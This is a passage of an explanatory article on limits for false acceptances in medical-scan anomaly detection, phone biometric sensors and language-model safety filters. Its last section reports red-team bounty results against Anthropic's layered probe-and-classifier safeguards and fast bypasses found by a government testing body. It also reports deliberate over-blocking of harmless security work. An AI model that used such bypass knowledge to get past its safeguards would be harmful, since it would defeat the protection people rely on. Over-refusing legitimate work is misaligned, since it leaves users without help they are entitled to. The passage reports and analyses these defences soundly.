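where *N* is the number of unknown scans found so far and *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, which the researchers set at 20%. The factor *c* is 1 while doctors read everything, and it grows with the share of unknown scans that only the random checks reveal. After 350 unknown scans the margin is 4.9 percentage points, so the system can accept almost nothing that resembles them. After 5,000 it is about 1.5 points, and the estimated rate can rise to 3.5%.

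### What the guarantee covers

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the false-acceptance rate stays within the limit at all times. An ordinary confidence interval would not guarantee this, because the system checks its results after every scan and its past thresholds determine which scans get labeled.

The proof assumes that scans arrive independently, that the mix of scans doesn't change, and that extreme scores are rare. A change in the kind of unknown scan affects the false-acceptance rate, but a change in the familiar scans or in the share of unknown scans does not. Independence is doubtful in a hospital, where one badly adjusted scanner can produce hundreds of similar images in a week.

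The method also relies on correct labels. Suppose doctors recognise every unknown scan that the detector rejects but only half of those it accepts, which probably look more ordinary. If the system then estimates a false-acceptance rate of 5%, the true rate is about 9.5%.

Even with perfect labels, the system can accept every scan of a rare kind and still meet a 5% limit on false acceptances, if that kind makes up no more than about 4% of the unknown scans.

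### How long doctors must read everything

The researchers simulated 100,000 inputs, with scores for familiar and unknown inputs drawn from two overlapping bell curves. The table gives the average number of inputs people had to label before the system accepted anything, and the number before its false-acceptance rate stayed within one percentage point of the 5% limit.

| Share of inputs that are unknown | Inputs before the first acceptance | Inputs before the rate is close to 5% |
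|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 40,240 |

In every row, the system needed about 354 unknown inputs before it could start. If only 1% of a hospital's scans are unknown, doctors would have to read about 35,000 scans to reach that number. A one-off test of a fixed threshold needs only 59 unknown inputs, with none missed, but it doesn't cover later changes to the threshold.

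These waiting times depend on a margin that the researchers tuned on simulated coin tosses, because the margin in their proof is much wider. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, the proven margin would require about 17,000 unknown inputs before the first acceptance. If 1% of scans are unknown, that means about 1.7 million scans. A hospital could use the tuned margin, but it could not cite the proof as evidence.

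Vishwakarma and colleagues also tested the method on standard collections of everyday photographs. A fixed threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images far exceeded the 5% limit. The adaptive system stayed below the limit, but a version without the margin did not. The paper uses brain scans as an illustration, but its experiments include no medical images.

### When a new kind of scan appears

Halfway through one simulation, the researchers moved the scores of unknown inputs closer to those of familiar ones. A threshold that accepted exactly 5% of the old unknowns would accept about 8% of the new ones. A system that estimates its false-acceptance rate from all past labels reacts slowly to this change, because thousands of old unknowns outweigh the first new ones.

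Their remedy is to use only the most recent unknown inputs, for example the last 5,000. Using fewer inputs widens the margin, so the system keeps sending doctors more familiar scans than it needs to. The system declares a change when the estimated rate *minus* the margin exceeds 5%. It can then keep adjusting or start again with doctors reading every scan.

Restarting is safer, but a hospital would need staff ready for it. If 1% of scans are of an unknown kind, each restart would give doctors about 35,000 more scans to read. The rule also can't detect a new kind of scan until there are enough examples of it, so a rare disease could go unnoticed for years.

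### Adapting the score as well

A better threshold can't help much if the score doesn't separate familiar scans from unknown ones well. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, therefore also train a new score on the unknown inputs that people find. A small network computes this score from the main model's features. The system retrains the network after every 100 new unknowns at first and less often later. It adopts a new score only if that score accepts clearly more of the familiar inputs than the current one, and then sets the threshold much as before.

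With small everyday photographs and a weak initial score, this raised the share of familiar images accepted by more than 40%, and the false-acceptance rate stayed below 5%. However, the new system's score had specialised in the old unknowns, so when the unknown inputs changed, the system initially exceeded the limit by more than the threshold-only version did, but it recovered quickly.

The proof covers a version of the system that sets the threshold for each new score using only inputs that arrived after that score was trained. The experiments reused the training inputs, which risks making a score look better than it is. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why reusing them worked well.

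They also simulated different limits, with 20% of inputs unknown.

| Limit on false acceptances | Inputs before the first acceptance | Familiar inputs accepted after 100,000 | Best possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004 | 49.6% | 71.1% |
| 5% | 2,534 | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 672 | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 209 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% made the wait 26 times as long. Having people check 5% of accepted inputs instead of 20% mattered much less. It cut the number of labels from about 46,000 to 36,000 and barely changed the final error rates.

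### Where the 5% comes from

Vishwakarma and colleagues give 5% only as an example of an acceptable rate. Lin, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, from the same group, make a stronger claim in an earlier workshop paper, *Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human-in-the-Loop*. Its abstract states that applications such as medical diagnosis require a rate of at most 5%, but cites no clinical rule or study.

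Yamada and colleagues argue for strictness on the clinical grounds that a false cancer finding may only lead to more tests, while a missed cancer can be fatal. This is a good reason to care more about false acceptances than false rejections, but it doesn't justify choosing 5% over 1% or 10%. Accepting an unknown scan also isn't the same as missing a cancer.

A hospital could derive its own limit from the risk chain. Suppose it tolerates one serious error from accepted unknown scans in every 100,000 scans. If 1% of scans are unknown, the software's answer is dangerous for 20% of those it accepts, and later checks miss half of the dangerous answers, then

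$$a = \frac{10^{-5}}{0.01 \times 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.01$$

and the limit is 1%. If a doctor reviews every answer and misses only 5% of the dangerous ones, the limit rises to 10%. On these assumptions, 5% is too loose for the first hospital and stricter than necessary for the second.

### Extra readings per 10,000 scans

The best possible shares in Yamada and colleagues' simulation give a rough estimate of how much more reading time a stricter limit requires. The table assumes that 100 of 10,000 scans are unknown and that doctors check 5% of accepted scans. It also assumes two minutes per reading, the time that *Clinical utility of foundation models in musculoskeletal MRI for biomarker fidelity* assumes for knee scans that software forwards to a radiologist.

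| Per 10,000 scans | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown scans accepted | 5 | 1 |
| Unknown scans sent to a doctor | 95 | 99 |
| Familiar scans sent needlessly | 1,079 | 2,861 |
| Random checks of accepted scans | 441 | 352 |
| Total readings | 1,615 | 3,312 |
| Reading time | 54 hours | 110 hours |

The stricter limit keeps four more unfamiliar scans from the software, but it requires about 1,700 more readings by a doctor. Those readings take about 57 hours, or 14 hours for each of the four scans. That could be worthwhile if the software often makes fatal mistakes on such scans, but the same hours might prevent more harm elsewhere in the hospital.

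Rejections are much less of a burden if doctors already read every scan and use the software as a second opinion. The doctor then reads a rejected scan without the software's help, so the hospital can set a very strict limit on false acceptances. The readings in the table are extra work only when the software would otherwise have handled the scan alone.

### How well the next layer reads

The table counts a scan as safe once it reaches a doctor, but doctors also make mistakes. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* is a retrospective study of 93,319 chest X-rays from county and township clinics in Yichang, China. Radiologists had found 70 of the 273 tuberculosis cases. Software flagged 229 of them, along with more than 13,000 people who did not have the disease.

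If radiologists read only the flagged images, their workload would fall by 85%. They would find between 70 and 229 cases, depending on how much they trusted the software when it contradicted their own reading. These were not specialist hospitals, and other radiologists may do far better. But a hospital that counts its doctors as a safety layer should measure how often they miss cases.

Doctors' errors also limit what a better detector can achieve. Suppose the software is wrong about half of the unknown scans it accepts, and a doctor is wrong about 10% of those the detector passes on. In the example above, the 5% limit leads to 2.5 software errors and 9.5 doctor errors, a total of 12. The 1% limit leads to 10.4 errors in total. Cutting false acceptances by 80% cuts errors by only 13%.

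Even that gain could disappear if doctors read less carefully under the heavier load. If their error rate rose from 10% to 12%, the stricter limit would cause slightly more errors than the looser one. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* warns that radiologists who spend most of their time on normal images may be more likely to miss abnormal ones. In the example, unknown scans make up only about 6% of readings under the 5% limit and 3% under the 1% limit.

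### Control charts for radiology

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested detectors on real medical images. They used control charts, which factory engineers use to notice when a machine starts to produce faulty parts. The detector compares each image's features with the average features of familiar images, and rejects the image if the similarity is more than three standard deviations from its usual value.

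| Familiar images | Unknown images | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices across the body | CT slices in other directions | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Adult chest X-rays | CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-rays | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 14.6% | 14.9% |
| Chest X-rays from a US collection | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 14.8% | 17.4% |

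(For the first row, the paper's text and its results table disagree slightly. The figures here are from the text, which fits the reported accuracy better.)

The detector is good at flagging images of the wrong type but much worse at flagging images from the wrong type of patient. New classes within one type of image can be even harder to detect. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an FPR95 of 38% on bowel tissue and of 56% and 74% on two collections of skin images.

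If the similarities followed a bell curve, the three-standard-deviation rule would reject about 0.3% of familiar images. The measured rates are between three and almost 60 times as high, so a hospital can't predict its doctors' workload from the rule alone. The CT test was also easier than it looks, because the researchers trained the network on labelled slices from all three directions. An autoencoder trained without those labels accepted almost 99% of the slices it should have rejected. The chest X-ray tests were closer to presenting the network with something new, because it had learned only to distinguish healthy chests from diseased ones.

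Zamzmi and colleagues also monitored whole days of images. They simulated a hospital that processes 100 images a day, and after a month they increased the share of unknown ones. Their best chart adds up small deviations from one day to the next:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - \mu - k)$$

Here *x* is the day's average unfamiliarity, *μ* is its normal value, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm sounds when the sum *S* passes a set level. A single odd day affects the sum only briefly, but a lasting change keeps increasing it. When the share of wrongly oriented CT slices rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%, the chart raised an alarm within two days, after about eight such slices. A small rise in images that were not chest X-rays triggered an alarm on the first day. The chart also detected children's X-rays within a day, but it had already raised false alarms before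 any were added.

Such a chart could supplement Vishwakarma and colleagues' method, which assumes that the kind of unfamiliar input doesn't change. It can't replace a check on each scan, because one dangerous image hardly affects a day's average. It also doesn't show why the average has changed, so someone has to find out whether the hospital has a new scanner, different patients or a labelling error.

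At least one hospital already uses control charts. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a radiotherapy department in Eindhoven that logs the organ outlines drawn by software alongside those used in treatment. In six months, the department's charts detected 93 outliers, 16 sudden shifts and one gradual drift. That is about four alarms a week, which a department can probably investigate.

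### Finding failed liver scans

A hospital may care less about whether a scan is unfamiliar than about whether the software failed on it. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested failure detection on software that a Texas cancer centre was already using to outline livers. The test used scans of 400 of the centre's own patients and 100 patients scanned elsewhere. Three readers judged each outline, counting it as a failure if at least a tenth of the liver slices needed correction. A majority of the readers judged 18 outlines to be failures.

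The best detector compares the outlines drawn by five versions of the network and measures how much of their surfaces agree to within 2 millimetres. It caught all 18 failures, while a detector based on the network's confidence caught nine.

| Best detector | The centre's own scans | Scans from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 13 of 13 | 5 of 5 |
| Good outlines flagged | 12% | 23% |
| Scans a doctor must review | About 15% | About 27% |

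Doctors would have to review nearly twice the share of scans when the scans came from other hospitals. Bennett and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 100% to 100% for the share of failures caught, but this understates the uncertainty. They calculated it by resampling their own data, which contained no misses, so no resample could contain one. With 18 failures, a true miss rate as high as 15% is still plausible.

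The threshold was chosen on 400 other scans to maximise the share of failures caught minus the share of good outlines flagged. This rule weights the two error rates equally, regardless of the harm or work each error causes. A hospital that considers a missed failure worse than a false alarm should use a stricter threshold.

The readers also disagreed about what counts as a failure. The most experienced radiologist judged 10% of the centre's own outlines to be failures, compared with 3% by majority vote. A system that learns its threshold from one doctor's labels could therefore behave quite differently from one that learns from another's.

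### What medical-device rules require

The work by Zamzmi and colleagues is research and does not bind manufacturers. The FDA's binding rules for this kind of software cover what manufacturers must test and disclose. For example, the rule for programs that move urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue (21 CFR 892.2080) requires the labelling to describe the compatible scanners, scanning protocols and requirements for input images. The labelling must also warn of situations where the program may fail, such as poor image quality. The rule sets no limit on the share of unsuitable images the program may accept.

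The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and to tell users about the risks that remain. The EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Neither law sets a false-acceptance rate for unfamiliar scans.

Software can check the scan type and patient's age recorded in the file against the labelling's list of suitable scans, but those records can be wrong, and they won't reveal an unfamiliar disease. A manufacturer that relies on a detector for such cases has to set a limit on the false-acceptance rate in its own risk analysis and show that the hospital has enough doctors to read the scans the detector rejects.

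## Phone unlocking: published limits on accepted fakes

Phone makers have to meet published limits on how often a fingerprint or face sensor accepts the wrong input, whereas medical-device rules let manufacturers decide how many unsuitable scans their software may accept. On Android, even the strongest class of sensor may accept up to 7% of fakes. Weaker sensors may accept more, but they have fewer uses, and the phone asks for a PIN or password more often.

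A phone's fingerprint sensor compares a finger with the owner's stored print, and a second check looks for signs that the finger is a fake. Engineers don't usually call these OOD detectors, but the case is informative because both checks have to reject inputs that nobody could collect in advance. The developers don't have prints from most of the people who might pick up the phone, and a thief may make a fake from a material the developers never tested.

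### Strangers and fakes

In biometrics, the false-acceptance rate is the share of attempts in which the sensor accepts another person's finger or face when that person isn't trying to imitate the owner. A separate rate covers fakes, such as a gelatin cast of the owner's finger or a photograph of the owner's face. *Better Biometrics in Android P* (Mohan, 2018) explains that the false-acceptance rate is a weak indicator of resistance to attack, because testers measure it on random inputs.

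Android requires a sensor to accept fewer than 0.002% of strangers, or one in 50,000, but allows sensors in the strongest class to accept up to 7% of fakes, a rate 3,500 times as high. A phone maker that advertised only the figure for strangers would mislead buyers about how hard the phone is to break into.

Phones can have a strict limit on how often they accept strangers because an owner who is falsely rejected only has to try again. Android recommends a false-rejection rate below 10%. The vehicle in the earlier worked example could allow a false-rejection rate of only 0.05% because its fallback was an emergency stop.

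### Android's three classes

Google's Android Open Source Project publishes a compatibility definition that lists what every Android device must do. The current version, for Android 17, distinguishes Level A fakes, which take little skill or money to make, from Level B fakes, which take more.

| | Class 3 (strongest) | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers accepted | Under 0.002% | Under 0.002% | Under 0.002% |
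| Fakes accepted, overall | At most 7% | At most 20% | At most 30% |
| Level A fakes | At most 7% | At most 20% | At most 30% |
| Level B fakes | At most 20% | At most 30% | At most 40% |
| Any single kind of fake | At most 40% | At most 40% | At most 40% |
| Permitted uses | Unlocking the phone, confirming the user to apps, releasing apps' cryptographic keys | Unlocking the phone, confirming the user to apps | Unlocking the phone |
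| When the phone asks for a PIN or password | Every 72 hours | Every 24 hours, and after 4 idle hours or 3 failed tries | Same as Class 2 |

(After four idle hours or three failed tries, a Class 3 sensor can take the place of the PIN if the phone has one.)

Cryptographic keys matter because an app can use them to approve a payment. Class 2 and 3 sensors, but not Class 1, must also have a protected path from the sensor to the decision, so that someone who has hacked the operating system can't feed in a false image.

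In 2018, according to Mohan, Google barred any sensor that accepted more than 7% of fakes from its new system for confirming users' identities to apps. Class 2 sensors, which can accept up to 20% of fakes, can now confirm users to apps but can't release keys.

### What the PIN adds

A phone unlocks with either an enrolled finger or the correct PIN, so the PIN can't stop a fake that the sensor has already accepted. It does limit how long the sensor stays in use and how many tries a thief gets. This reduces the number of encounters in the risk chain and leaves the other factors unchanged.

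Suppose a thief needs six hours to lift a fingerprint from the phone's glass and cast it in gelatin. A phone with only a Class 1 or Class 2 sensor will already require the PIN, because it has been idle for more than four hours. A Class 3 sensor keeps working until 72 hours after the last PIN entry. If the owner types the PIN only when the phone requires it, and the theft happens at a random moment, the thief finishes the cast before the 72-hour limit in 92% of cases. These time limits don't stop someone who made the fake before taking the phone, such as a relative with a good photograph.

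The limit on tries matters more against that person. Class 1 and Class 2 sensors allow three failures before the phone asks for another form of identification, while Class 3 sensors may allow up to 20. The table shows the chance that a fake opens the phone if the sensor just meets its overall limit.

| Class | Tries | If each try is independent | If a fake either always works or never does |
|---|---|---|---|
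| 3 | 20 | 77% | 7% |
| 2 | 3 | 49% | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 66% | 30% |

Real fakes probably fall between these extremes, since a good cast keeps working and a thief can adjust a poor one. If the tries are close to independent, the strongest class is the easiest to fool. A manufacturer can avoid this by allowing fewer tries, and a limit of five lowers the 77% to 30%.

The PIN is much harder to get past by guessing. The compatibility definition recommends waiting times that grow from one minute after five wrong guesses to nine years after 19. With these waits, a thief gets 12 guesses in the first day, or a 0.12% chance of finding a random four-digit PIN. The required waits are shorter and allow about 111 guesses, or a 1.1% chance. Many people choose predictable PINs, so the real chances are higher. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android 17 release* notes, the default limits on guessing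 are stricter than in earlier versions.

However, each extra PIN entry gives onlookers another chance to see the PIN. Mohan notes that biometrics protect people from this. Neither Mohan nor the compatibility definition gives a figure for how much extra PIN use makes up for accepting 20% or 30% of fakes. The direction of the rules is sensible, but they don't show whether the three classes end up equally safe.

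### FIDO certification

Sensor makers can also seek certification from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes signing in without passwords. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) define four levels for sensors built into sign-in devices.

| | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers accepted in the laboratory test | Under 1% | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | Under 0.01% |
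| Fakes accepted, for each kind | At most 15% | At most 15% | At most 7% | At most 7% |
| Test subjects for the stranger test | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |

At levels 1 and 2, the manufacturer must also submit its own evidence that the sensor accepts at most 0.01% of strangers, which is still five times the rate Android allows.

(The document contradicts itself on the first row. Its text requires 0.01% at levels 2 and 2+, not at 1+ and 2+. The table is probably right, because 25 subjects form only 300 pairs. At the 80% confidence FIDO asks for, a laboratory needs about 16,000 comparisons without an error to support a rate of 0.01%. The 245 subjects form 29,890 pairs.)

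FIDO is stricter than Android on fakes because its limit applies separately to each of 14 kinds of fake, six at Level A and eight at Level B. Most of Android's limits apply to averages across kinds. Suppose a sensor accepts 40% of one Level A kind and no other fakes, and a laboratory tests all 14 kinds equally often. The average is 6.7% for Level A and 2.9% overall, so the sensor qualifies for Class 3, Android's strongest class, but it would fail even FIDO's 15% limit. Android recommends, but does not require, that Class 3 sensors stay within 7% for every kind of fake.

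FIDO has a separate programme for services that compare a selfie with an identity document. These services may accept at most 7% of each kind of fake and less than 4% of all fakes combined. Using both limits seems better than using either alone, because a low overall rate can hide a weakness against one kind of fake, while a system that meets only the per-kind limit could still accept nearly 7% of every kind.

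The two organisations' percentages also measure slightly different things. Android counts single tries, while FIDO counts transactions, which can include several tries and last up to 30 seconds. Android also leaves out tries in which the phone couldn't capture enough data to attempt a match, whereas FIDO counts a transaction that ends this way as a rejected fake. If a laboratory presents 100 fakes once each and the phone can't capture enough data from 50 but accepts five of the rest, the rate is 10% under Android's rule and 5% under FIDO's.

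### How laboratories test fakes

Android requires independent testing of fake acceptance, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*. The test guide, the Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security*, describes a search for the sensor's weakest point followed by a count. For a face sensor, the steps are:

1. Make the fakes, which include printed photographs, photographs and videos on a screen, and 3D-printed masks. Testers cut eye-holes in a paper photograph and bend it at the cheeks, because a little depth can help it pass.
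2. Check that each kind of fake would pass as the owner if the fake detection were off. A fake that fails this check doesn't count.
3. Move the fake around the phone in steps of 10 degrees and find the position that unlocks it most reliably.
4. Enrol at least ten people, try each person's fake at least ten times in that position, and divide the number of successes by the number of tries.

For fingerprints, testers lift a print from a surface and copy it in materials such as gelatin, latex paint or wood glue.

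The result therefore reflects the worst-case position of the fake but is an average over people. If a test covers ten people, and fakes of one person's face work in seven tries out of ten while fakes of the other nine never work, the rate is 7% and the sensor qualifies for Class 3, even though that one owner has very little protection. The guide says that sensors can perform much worse for some groups of people and that testers should look for this when they search for the weakest point, but the formula still averages the results.

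The measured rate is also imprecise. The guide recommends a margin of error of five percentage points, so a measured 7% can mean a true rate between 2% and 12%. The minimum of 100 tries gives about that margin if the tries are independent. A sensor with a true rate of 12% would then score 7% or less about one time in 13. Repeated tries with the same person's fake are unlikely to be independent, so 100 tries spread across ten people provide less evidence than 100 independent tries.

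Testing a sensor against strangers takes far less work than testing it against fakes. A laboratory records each person once, and software compares everyone's recordings with everyone else's, so 245 subjects produce nearly 30,000 comparisons. But someone has to make each fake and hold it up to the sensor by hand. At the guide's estimate of 30 seconds a try, showing that a sensor accepts fewer than 0.002% of fakes would take about 1,250 hours, even if it rejected every fake and every try counted as independent.

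### A new kind of fake

These rates apply only to the kinds of fake that the laboratory tried. The face test in the Android guide mainly uses copies of the owner's face and leaves out other attacks, such as shining LEDs at the sensor or showing it a pattern that acts as a master key. The guide says that such attacks had not yet worked against sensors that measure depth, but that nothing in principle prevents them. It considers it plausible that future research will find one that works, in which case Google would revise the test. The fingerprint test likewise depends on which materials are cheap and available today.

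For example, FIDO's revision history shows that it added deepfake videos to its face tests in August 2023, so earlier certificates provide no direct evidence of how well a system rejects them.

Results for 14 kinds of fake provide a little evidence about a fifteenth. If the new kind were a random addition to the list, it would have a one in 15 chance of fooling the sensor more often than any of the others. But manufacturers have tuned their sensors against the known kinds, and an attacker will look for whatever works best, so the real chance is probably much higher.

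### Where the numbers come from

Google's published reason for the 7% limit, given by Mohan, is that most fingerprint sensors had a fake-acceptance rate of about 7%, which made it a suitable starting point for other kinds of sensor. The limit is therefore based on what the technology could do rather than on a tolerable number of break-ins. An Android Open Source Project draft for Android 9 recommended the 7% limit for sensors other than fingerprint readers but didn't require it, though it already required the 0.002% limit on accepting strangers.

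Mohan expected that Google might lower the 7% limit as sensors improved, but it is still 7% in Android 17. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* argue that a sensor should be called strong only if it accepts closer to 1% of fakes. A 1% limit would be practical to test, since it would need about 300 independent tries, all of them unsuccessful, which would take about two and a half hours. It is less clear how many sensors could meet that limit without rejecting their owners too often.

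The compatibility definition gives no reason for the 0.002%, 20% or 30%. The clauses that set FIDO's 7% and 15% limits don't explain those figures either, except to note that manufacturers will aim well below any limit to be sure of passing. The figures have changed a good deal. A draft from January 2018 allowed up to 20% for most kinds of fake and up to 50% for the rest. FIDO tightened its limit to 7% in 2020 and added the 15% level a year later.

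FIDO explains a few of its other numbers. In the stricter tier of the selfie programme, a system must accept fewer than one stranger in 3,000, because that is about the lowest rate a test with 100 people can support. FIDO also calculates how many fingers an owner may enrol, since each extra finger gives a stranger another chance of a match. The combined rate, calculated with the earlier formula for repeated inputs, must not exceed one in 10,000. A sensor that accepts one stranger in 50,000 can therefore store five fingers, while one that accepts one in 10,000 can store one.

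## Language models: filters against dangerous requests

People trying to misuse a language model can choose what they submit and try again, so companies that offer powerful models to the public filter out requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. In one test by the AI company Anthropic, people competing for bounties found one serious way past its filters in about 198,000 attempts. Attackers learn from failures and can reuse whatever succeeds, so this result doesn't mean that each attack has a one in 198,000 chance of working. Anthropic's documents justifying its releases set no limit on the false-acceptance rate. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models until its filters improve.

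These filters score how harmful an exchange looks, not how unfamiliar it is, so they are not OOD detectors. They should block a familiar, plainly worded request for a nerve agent recipe and allow a bizarre but harmless poem. The unknown input here is a dangerous request phrased in a way that the filter's training didn't cover, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of dangerous requests that get through.

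### The layers around a public model

Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards are what allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, describes how the cybersecurity safeguards work:

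1. The model may refuse the request itself, because Anthropic trained it to.
2. A probe screens every exchange. It is a small calculation on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text.
3. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines the exchanges that the probe flags. The two scores together determine whether to block.
4. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request.

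Anthropic also monitors use after the fact, so it may find misuse the live filters missed and close accounts. Finally, it responds to incidents, for example by retraining a filter after someone reports a way past it.

Anthropic tested the model's own refusals with the filters off, using prompts in seven languages. Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer to 5.3% of harmful prompts. In the company's chat app, which adds safety instructions to every conversation, it did so for 0.5%. Those instructions also made the model refuse 0.34% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, up from none. The grading was strict and counted some answers as harmful even though they discouraged the harm, because they included practical detail.

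Multiplying the 5.3% by the filters' miss rate would be too optimistic, since wording that misleads the model may also mislead the probe.

A needless block does little harm to most users if a weaker model answers instead, so Anthropic can tolerate many of them. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic's cybersecurity filters deliberately block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, which the company calls a "safety margin" in a later post. The needless blocks mainly hinder people who defend computer systems, because much of their work resembles an attack and the weaker model may not be good enough for it.

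### One serious bypass in 198,000 attempts

Anthropic modelled these safeguards on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on artificial examples that follow a written set of rules called the constitution. The published tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version, which used one filter for the user's request and another for the model's answer. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and required about 23% more computation.

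In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested that design and compared it with three newer ones. They asked testers to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of points that a full answer should contain. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from an unprotected model. A method that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

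| Design | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer (2025 design) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that checks the answer together with the request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

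The clearest result is that the newest design needs less computation. If the 2025 design still added about 23% to the computation needed to run the model, the newest would add less than 1%.

The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found between three and four serious bypasses on average in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time at that rate, and almost half the time at the third design's rate. The three newer designs together had eight bypasses in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that checking the answer together with the request helps, but the questions and bounties also changed between tests.

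Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but in their own retest the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Two of the newer designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so the false-rejection rate may be lower.

They set the main thresholds for the first three designs so that the filters would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. Like the image researchers' 95% threshold, this fixes the refusal rate first, and the false-acceptance rate depends on the resulting threshold. However, a 0.1% refusal rate is low enough for a product.

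The definition of success matters too. A method that produced complete answers to two questions and nothing on the other six wouldn't count as a serious bypass, but it might be enough for someone who lacked only those two answers. Anthropic concentrates on broad methods because they help with many steps of a plan. That reasoning fits an attacker who needs help throughout better than it fits an expert with one gap.

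### When both filters have to flag a request

Any one of six channels could stop the driverless freight train, but a two-stage filter blocks a request only if both stages catch it, because the second stage receives only what the first has flagged. If the first stage flags 95% of dangerous requests and the second blocks 90% of those, together they block 85.5%. The remaining 14.5% get through, which is more than either stage would miss alone. If either stage could block a request by itself and their errors were independent, only 0.5% would get through.

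Developers can set the first stage's threshold low enough to miss very little, because a false alarm there only uses some extra computing. In Cunningham and colleagues' final design, the probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage and the system refused 0.05%, so more than 99 in 100 flagged exchanges continued normally.

OpenAI screens biology content in two stages. According to its system card, OpenAI decided to treat its GPT-5 reasoning model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which means stronger safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues describe the design as a fast filter that checks whether content concerns biology, followed by a filter that uses more computation to examine what the first one flags. Anthropic's first stage is instead designed to detect attempts to get past the safeguards. A subject is probably harder to disguise than an intention, but a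 topic filter has to send all biology content, including students' homework, to the second stage.

The two stages help most if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate filter's scores than two separate filters' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a filter's also stopped more of the attacks in a stored collection than averaging two filters' scores did. The second result is more convincing than the pixel comparison proposed for the train, because it measures combined performance on actual attacks. They chose the averaging weights using the same attacks, which slightly favours the combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

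### Why the rate is not a fixed probability

An attacker looks for the inputs that a filter handles worst, whereas a car is no more likely to meet an overturned lorry if its detector is bad at recognising lorries. The formula for the probability of at least one false acceptance in repeated tries assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but an attacker's chances can improve with practice.

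The denominator is also partly arbitrary. If testers had sent another 198,000 hopeless requests, the rate of serious bypasses would have halved without any change in the filter. Hours of work are a somewhat better measure. The testers spent about 1,736 hours in total, but the person who found the bypass needed 30, or about 3,400 attempts at the average pace of 114 an hour. The overall average combines this person with the other testers, most of whom found nothing.

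More skilled people do better still. Bounty hunters found no method that got past the third design on all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the launch version of Fable 5. SC World reports that within a few hours the institute had a bypass for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended this to attacks with several steps, but it did not complete any long attack. The institute warned that its testing time was short and its methods were new, so these times don't measure how strong the safeguards are.

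Success rates also depend heavily on what counts as one attack. On a stored collection of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, nearly 3,000 times the rate of serious bypasses per attempt in the live test. Someone could quote either number as the filter's failure rate, but the two tests used different defences, and the first counted a single harmful answer as a success while the second required six.

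Feedback helps attackers too. Anthropic's users can see when a filter has switched them to the weaker model. The company had planned to hide a different safeguard, which limited help with developing advanced AI models. It reversed that plan within 48 hours, after strong objections, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Hidden blocking would give attackers less information, but honest users would get worse answers without knowing why.

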